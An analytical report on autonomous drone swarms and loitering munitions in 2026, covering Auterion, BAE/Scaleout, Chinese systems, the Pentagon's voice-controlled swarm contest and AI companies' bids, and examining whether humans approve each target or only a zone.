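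The best-documented demonstration took place on January 13, 2026, at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, where one operator attacked three targets with three drones carrying live armor-piercing warheads. The operator "assigned objectives and authorized effects", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which relies on Auterion's press release. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* adds that the software handled navigation, formation flying, terminal guidance and keeping the drones out of one another's way. The Straits Times, describing a Pentagon video, says the operator selects a target and the software does the rest.

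In all three accounts a person authorizes the attack, and in the third a person also selects a target. The accounts don't specify whether the operator gave three authorizations or one for the whole group. This makes little difference on a range where everyone knows the three targets in advance. In combat, a single authorization for three objects is reliable only if the operator has looked carefully at each one, including the least familiar.

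The accounts also differ on the timing. Auterion said in its release that the three drones struck at the same time, while The Straits Times saw drones hitting targets "in quick succession". The video is evidence that the drones hit something, but it doesn't show what the operator saw before authorizing the strikes. The trade press relied mostly on the company's account for that.

Nemyx appears to coordinate a real swarm. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says the drones communicate and attack targets in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. Reassigning targets in flight is newer than ranking them. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in salvos in which the first missile attacks the most important target and the second attacks the next.

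Reassigning a drone changes what the operator's approval covers. Suppose an operator approves attacks on a radar, a missile launcher and a truck, and sends one drone to each. If air defenses shoot down the drone assigned to the radar, the one heading for the truck may turn toward the radar instead. The operator has already approved that target, but the second drone may arrive a minute later and from a different side. This hardly matters for a radar in a field, but the operator would need to look again if the target were a launcher parked on a street.

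According to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), each drone keeps trying to complete its task even if it loses all contact with the operator. If the task is to hit a particular launcher that the operator picked on a screen, losing contact removes only the chance to call off the attack, but if it is to destroy vehicles in a wood, the drone has to choose them. The reports of the Florida test support the first reading, but the words "objective" and "task" could fit either.

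Meier pointed to the same feature when he said the customer trusted the system enough to put live warheads on drones that the operator doesn't directly control. He probably meant that the operator doesn't fly the drones, since the operator had authorized the strikes. Someone who read only that quotation could easily conclude that nobody had authorized them.

Meier told Resilience Media that Auterion had shown swarms of 22 drones with the Marine Corps and expected "way higher numbers". Militarnyi dates a Nemyx test in Germany to December 2025. On-screen text in an Auterion video that Army Recognition analyzed reads "Swarm Strike Mission Phase II" and "Launch swarm". The launch button alone doesn't show whether the operator has to press another before the drones attack.

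It is uncertain whether Nemyx has been used in combat. In February 2026 Chip.pl reported that Auterion expected Nemyx to debut at the Ukrainian front within months, and The Straits Times later wrote that the capability might already be in use there. Neither report describes an attack. Ukrainian soldiers use Auterion's kits every day, but these kits help a single drone hit a single target, so their use isn't evidence of a swarm.

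Helsing, a German defense company, makes a similar claim about Altra, software that connects reconnaissance and attack drones. When Helsing introduced its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it said one operator could direct a swarm of HX-2s through Altra. It also said the drone could search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, and that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions.

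Helsing promises an operator in or on the loop, and an operator on the loop doesn't have to order each attack. Being on the loop also requires a link to the drone, and the HX-2 is supposed to be able to operate without one. If the link fails before anyone has picked a target and the drone keeps searching, the operator is neither in nor on the loop. Helsing could keep its promise by making the drone break off in that case, or by counting the order to search as the critical decision.

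### A single drone in Sweden

In a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, a drone ranked several possible targets, chose one and bombed it without being ordered to attack that target. BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish arm of the British weapons company, held the demonstration as part of a program for a cheap loitering munition. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, supplied the targeting software.

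Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a mission that a person started by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located the objects it recognized and ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication with the ground. A pilot stood by to take control if something went wrong.

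The article's headline says the drones "require no human input", but people had set limits, including the map that Amir reported. So people approved a zone, and the software accepted the target. The standby pilot was on the loop only if he had a live picture and a working link. Even a drone that can finish its mission without a link may have one during a test.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the method and describes what the company calls an arctic strike demonstration, held at Karlskoga at minus 18 degrees Celsius. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate event. It may have been, since Scaleout lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, and doesn't mention an engineering vehicle. Both demonstrations probably used much the same software.

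The drone's computer checks about 30 camera frames a second for the types of vehicle it was trained to recognize. It estimates how far away each vehicle is by comparing its apparent size with the approximate real size of that type. A single estimate can be off by up to 5 percent, but averaging many of them reduced the error to one or two meters. A scoring formula then ranks everything the drone has found. People can adjust the criteria before the mission, and the ranking changes in flight as new camera data comes in.

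Scaleout hasn't published its formula, but a made-up example shows how such a ranking works. Suppose the mission planners give a launcher 10 points and a radar 6, and the software multiplies the points by its confidence in the identification. If it is 50 percent sure of a launcher and 90 percent sure of a radar, they score 5 and 5.4, so it attacks the radar. The planners decided how much each type of target is worth, but they didn't decide to attack this radar or know that it existed. Scaleout mentions the type of object, the number of sightings and the confidence of the recognition as factors, but nothing about people nearby.

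The software can also change targets. If the selected vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and resumes the attack when it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout doesn't describe a check that this is the same vehicle, so the drone could mistake one truck for a similar one on the same road. The recognition models also had difficulty in fog during the tests.

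The designers could easily have included a person. Scaleout built the software in separate parts, so a drone can search and report without starting an attack, and says customers can choose the level of autonomy to suit their rules of engagement. In the BAE test, about two minutes were left after the search. With a link, someone could have studied the chosen vehicle for 20 seconds while the drone flew toward it, without delaying the bomb. The designers left the person out to show that the drone could cope without a link, and the test did show this.

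The Swedish drone flew alone, so it cooperated less than Pasika's drones did, and it had far more freedom to choose what it attacked. Scaleout describes a shared record of detections that drones in a group could update whenever they have a radio link, but it calls dividing search areas and handing over targets the "next step".

According to Amir, BAE's own account of the event left out the strike, so someone who read only that account would not have learned that a drone had chosen and bombed a target. Scaleout advertises that there was "no operator in the loop" and writes on its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* page that logic on board the drone "selects targets". A startup looking for military customers has good reason to publicize this, while a large weapons company has reasons to say less, because its shareholders and host governments follow the debate over autonomous weapons. BAE may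 also have considered the strike a small part of a longer event.

A NATO startup program gave a Scaleout project 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites. Tom's Hardware found no order from NATO and no use in combat. The phrase "NATO-backed" in some headlines therefore suggests more official support than there was.

### Chinese swarms and China's definition

Chinese claims about swarms emphasize how many drones one person or vehicle can control. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. In March, it presented Atlas, a system in which one command vehicle controls up to 96 drones.

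Readers cannot tell from either number who picks the targets. OFFSET's commanders directed about a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, and a Chinese soldier could send 200 drones to search an area in much the same way. If each of Atlas's 96 drones found a separate target, one person spending 20 seconds on each would need 32 minutes to approve them all. But the vehicle may carry several operators, only some of the drones may be armed, or several may attack the same target, any of which would make it easier to approve each target. The accounts come from state media that want to advertise the army's progress, so the numbers are better evidence of what China wants others to believe than of what its soldiers can do in combat.

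China's official position would permit a swarm that chooses its own targets inside a zone. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately, and can learn and develop in ways people didn't expect. A 2022 Chinese paper called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable, but accepted other autonomous weapons if people keep them under control and can suspend them at any time.

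Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since they couldn't stop it or predict what it would attack. The definition excludes a swarm with a recall button, even if its software selects every target. It also excludes the Swedish drone, because its pilot could take over. The Geneva text of September 2026, which China did not block, instead defines these weapons by what they can do. The Swedish drone is a lethal autonomous weapon by that test, and so is any Chinese swarm with a mode that lets the drones pick their own targets.

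## American programs after Replicator, 2025–2026

Replicator ended without software that could command a mixed swarm, so in January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million to develop it. The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken or typed words into orders for many drones, boats and ground vehicles at once. Officials promised that people would remain in charge, but did not specify whether a commander would approve every target or only a zone.

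### From a working group to a command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator in late 2025. That December, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group was working on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate program, Drone Dominance, would buy small ones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*.

The group's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget, according to Defense One's opinion piece *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. The rest depended on reconciliation, a separate budget procedure in Congress whose prospects the piece called uncertain. If Congress approved the money, the group would have up to five years to commit it.

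Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wanted a permanent headquarters. He first told Congress about a "sub-unified command", which would sit inside an existing command, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. On September 30, 2026, he announced something larger, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The military has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

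Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon planned to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command, with weaker buying powers, in its draft of the 2027 defense bill.

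The memo describes the command's mission as working with industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't mention human approval of attacks. That omission isn't evidence of how the command would authorize an attack, because the sentence is about buying and organizing, and the department's policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09.

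### The prize for voice-controlled swarms

The Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the Navy opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on January 13, 2026, and gave companies twelve days to apply. Companies would go through increasingly difficult "sprints" and drop out if they failed one, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). NextGenDefense adds that the Pentagon wanted only software, which had to work with its existing vehicles and keep the swarm within limits set by the operator.

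*Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes five phases of the contest. The first covers only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The Pentagon's wording for the later phases includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The first phrase suggests that the drones share what they find with one another and perhaps with the operator. "Termination" could mean the end of a flight or the destruction of a target. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets the term as including attacks. That is probably right, because a defense official said when the contest opened that the software would affect the vehicles' "lethality". Neither phrase specifies who accepts a target.

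Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG at the time, came closest to defining the human role. He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This demands more than Hicks's promise that a human would be responsible, because it concerns what the person knows while the swarm is operating. But a commander can understand that her drones are attacking trucks on a certain road without having approved any of those trucks as targets. Donovan also wanted attacks at "increased speed and tempo", which would leave her less time to understand them.

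The guidance for companies is more specific about lost radio links. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a requirement that the software keep working when communications are intermittent. The software must also show operators realistically how well they can reach the drones and what the drones will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

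Suppose a commander cancels an attack by ten drones, but five of them last responded three minutes ago. At 20 meters a second, those five could have flown another 3.6 kilometers. A screen that displays only "attack canceled" would mislead her. A better one would show which drones had confirmed the order and what the others were programmed to do without it. She still couldn't stop the five, but if she had known beforehand that the link was likely to fail, she could have given them a smaller area or an earlier deadline.

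On November 19, 2026, the department announced that the program had advanced. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead the project to set up the new command, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The phrase covers anyone who gives a swarm orders, however broad.

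Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The department planned to publish the results when the competition ended. Software can reduce an operator's workload by taking over the flying or by no longer requiring her to approve targets, and the results would be more useful if they separated the two. If evaluators rewarded any reduction in workload, a company could improve its score by removing approvals.

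### What a spoken order approves

The guidance gives two sample commands. One, to place craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left", concerns only movement. The other is for the vehicles to hold position and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow it, software has to identify threats and select a response. The vehicles might report the threat, follow it or attack it, depending on earlier instructions.

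A hypothetical captain has ten armed drones near a bridge. Her tablet shows video of three vehicles, and the drones are ready to attack. The table lists five things she might say.

| Spoken order | What she has decided | Kind of approval |
|---|---|---|
| "Drones one to five, move north of the bridge." | Where the drones go | None, because she has not ordered an attack |
| "Hit the launcher I've marked." | Which object to attack | Each target |
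| "Hit all three vehicles I've marked." | Which three objects to attack | Each target, if she looked at all three |
| "For twenty minutes, hit any launcher that crosses the bridge." | The area, the time and the kind of target | Zone |
| "Keep the enemy off the bridge." | The result she wants | Zone at most, with the software choosing the kinds of target too |

The last order is the kind Donovan asked for when he said commanders should state "desired effects" in plain language. Officers often give such orders to other officers and expect them to work out the details. But software that receives this order has to determine whether an unarmed truck counts as the enemy, whether an attack is necessary at all, and how long the order lasts. A person who approves a zone usually names the kind of target too, but a commander who gives this order doesn't, unless the software prompts her to.

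Words for places are just as important. If the captain says "hit the vehicles near the bridge", the software has to convert "near" into a distance. A 300-meter radius covers nine times the area of a 100-meter radius, and the larger circle may include a village. Speech recognition also adds errors, particularly in a noisy place. Breaking Defense says voice control is probably the project's biggest challenge.

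Designers could solve much of this by making the software repeat the order before acting on it, as pilots repeat instructions to air traffic controllers. The captain would see a frame around every vehicle the software had selected to attack and confirm each one. If the software instead showed her a circle on a map and the words "all vehicles", she would be confirming a zone. She would say the same sentence in both designs, so a recording of her voice would not show which kind of approval she gave.

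A Pentagon video from the same month covers the first experiment in a related program, Swarm Forge, in which a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator says the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets. The experiment was probably the Florida test described earlier, although Breaking Defense dates it to January 8 and other reports date the Florida test to January 13.

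Both descriptions could be accurate. The operator may have marked three tanks, and the lead drone may then have found them again with its own camera and passed their positions to the others. In that case, the narrator was describing how the drone recognized the tanks, while Auterion was describing the operator's approval of them as targets. Auterion's account is more specific about the operator's role, but neither account includes the operator's screen or the order.

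### What the companies offered to do

Several AI companies tried to join the contest while setting limits on their part in it. OpenAI did not bid, but two defense companies included its technology in winning bids. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, with no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or "targeting authority". The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), which carried that report, adds that OpenAI would supply its open-source model, not its most advanced ones.

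One of the two bids divided the work among four companies. Applied Intuition would build the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the "orchestration" software that controls the drones. A diagram in the bid showed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines.

OpenAI's restriction therefore keeps its software from choosing targets, but the software could still affect which ones the drones attack. If it translated "near the bridge" as within 300 meters when the commander meant 100, the rest of the system could follow the instruction and hit the wrong truck. According to The Decoder, defense officials who worried about generative AI in weapons wanted to limit it to translation. That would keep a chatbot from flying the drones, but someone would still have to check the translation.

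The division of work could also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. OpenAI could truthfully say that it only passed on the commander's words, and the maker of the orchestration software could say that it only carried out its instructions. The commander might say that she never meant that truck. Investigators would need a record of her words, the translated instruction and anything she confirmed on the screen to find where the mistake occurred.

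Anthropic proposed using its model, Claude, to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that it did not involve using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted a joint research program with the Pentagon on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg couldn't find out why.

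SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI took a larger role. According to The Decoder, they were working on the entire project, which would include the later phases that deal with targets. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) notes that their owner, Elon Musk, had previously argued against making "new tools for killing people".

Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest on February 11, a few weeks after submitting a proposal that the Pentagon had accepted. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The timing suggests that the review influenced the decision, though Google may have had other reasons.

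Most of what is known about the companies' limits comes from people who spoke anonymously about bids, not from contracts or finished software. Their accounts are fair evidence of what the companies meant to offer in January, and Bloomberg saw one bid that supports the account of OpenAI's role. But the contest was supposed to move from simple software to target sharing within months, and a company's role could have grown as the contest progressed.

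### The dispute over limits on autonomous weapons

While Anthropic was bidding, it was also pressing the Pentagon to guarantee that nobody would use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon refused, insisting that it could use commercial AI in any way American law allowed, whatever the manufacturer's rules. In late February 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

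Anthropic said it opposed "fully autonomous weapons" but, according to Bloomberg's source, did not think the swarm software in its bid crossed that line. The reason the source gave was that a human could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary, even if the project eventually produced lethal swarms.

That reasoning would allow what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a person only on the loop. If the source described Anthropic's position accurately, the company was willing to help build software that might later become part of such a weapon, as long as its own contribution did not choose the targets. It did not insist that a person approve every target in the finished system.

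But according to the contest's guidance, links were expected to fail. In a jammed area, a swarm that met Anthropic's condition at launch might no longer meet it ten minutes later. To keep meeting the condition, the drones would have to stop selecting new targets when they lost contact. Bloomberg's account of the bid doesn't mention such a rule.

Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its tools on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the terms included "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. Hicks had used nearly the same wording for Replicator, and a commander can satisfy it by approving a zone. Bloomberg's headline was *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Whether the deal is safer on autonomous weapons depends on the rest of the contract, because Altman's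 phrase does not require a person to select a target or to be able to stop an attack.

The two sides may have disagreed less about any particular swarm than about who sets the limits. The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations its software may support, especially if the supplier could withdraw the software during a war. Anthropic argued on technical grounds that AI was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. A contract would also have added a safeguard that the directive lacks, because a contractual limit stays in force until both parties agree to change it, while the department's leaders can revise its directive and in some cases waive it.

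### Whether the directive covers the software

Commentary from 2026 still treats the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as current policy. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) noted that the directive subordinates drones to human judgment, which differs from direct human control. Critics mostly objected to what the directive classifies as a weapon.

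*The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes an argument by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS that the directive wrongly defines autonomy by what the munition does. They say the important decisions come from higher-level software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and schedules attacks across hundreds of drones. They believe that leaving this software outside the definition creates a gap in accountability.

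An attack drone that can only fly to the object specified in a message, and cannot search for others, is semi-autonomous if a soldier sends the message. The Pentagon could later connect the same drone to software that searches video from other aircraft, picks out vehicles and sends the messages itself. The drone would work as before, but a person would no longer select the target. If officials review only the drone, they may never examine that change.

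The directive's wording may already cover this case. A person has to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, so officials could treat a drone and the software that assigns its targets as one autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande's criticism is therefore strongest as a warning about practice, because different offices buy the drones and the software, and each could assume that someone else is responsible for target selection. An amendment stating that a "weapon system" includes any software that assigns its targets would remove the doubt. Tan also favors updating the definitions over replacing them.

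The Defense One opinion piece on the budget describes growing anxiety among members of Congress that the directive cannot govern thousands of autonomous systems, but it doesn't name any of them or quote a hearing. It adds that keeping a human in the loop becomes "a mathematical impossibility" at that scale.

If 1,000 targets were available for the same two minutes and each judgment took 20 seconds, an army would need 167 operators. That is a lot of people, but not an impossible number for a force with thousands of drones, and it would need fewer if the targets appeared over an hour. There may also be fewer targets than drones at any one time, since many drones may be searching, relaying messages or attacking the same ship. Jamming remains a bigger obstacle than the number of operators.

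The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so lawmakers who want a person to approve each target would have to write that rule themselves. If they would accept approval of a zone instead, they could ask the Pentagon what limits on area, time and type of target it considers appropriate for a swarm.

*How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, proposes applying to autonomous systems the orders that commanders already give their units. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may attack only targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", it may attack anything not positively identified as friendly. The column recommends "weapons hold" for an autonomous system in crowded Tehran, so that a human would authorize each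 attack. It would allow either "weapons tight" or "weapons free" in a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait with few civilian ships.

In effect, the column calls for approval of each target in cities and approval of a zone at sea. Varying control with the surroundings makes sense and fits the directive. But the column's comparison with existing practice omits a change in who decides whether a contact is hostile. When a commander orders "weapons tight" today, a gunner or radar crew still makes that decision. In a swarm, software makes it, so the same order leaves less to human judgment. The looser status is riskier still, because a fishing boat that strays into the zone is unlikely to be positively identified as friendly.

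Zones also depend heavily on rules set before the attack, such as which objects are off limits and how much harm to civilians a commander may accept. Hegseth has complained about "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that focusing only on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians. If the rules are loose, an operator who looks at each target can still refuse to attack a truck full of families, but a swarm working within an approved zone has no such second check unless its designers built one.

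### The drones on order

At least one of the small attack drones the Pentagon was buying in 2026 had a clear description of the human role. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program tests competing models and orders more of those that score best. By October the department had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Neros says terminal guidance lets its Archer AI drone "fly itself to an operator-selected target" when jamming cuts the link, so a person approves each target if soldiers use it that way.

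Perennial says its drones delivered "precise, autonomous engagement", but also that operators flew them on day and night missions. The autonomy may have been limited to the final approach, as with Neros's drone, or it may have included finding the target. Neither company's statement describes the drones sharing information, so these orders are evidence of mass purchases but not of swarms.

Other systems would let one operator direct several drones. A 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit calls for a robot boat that can launch at least two drones, one of which might be a one-way attack model. The boat or its drones must detect, identify and track surface targets, and operators must be able to direct how the drones are used. An operator could do this by marking one ship or sending the drones to patrol a stretch of coast.

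The Pentagon also chose Shield AI to put Hivemind, its AI pilot software, on LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone. The announcement concerned future work, and it is not evidence that the one-way drones the United States used against Iran in 2026 coordinated with one another or selected their own targets. Such drones can fly to coordinates that people entered before takeoff, and even a large salvo used this way needs no swarm software. Adding an AI pilot would not necessarily change who picks the targets. The software might only avoid air defenses on the way to a building that an officer had chosen, or it might search an area for launchers and attack the ones it found.
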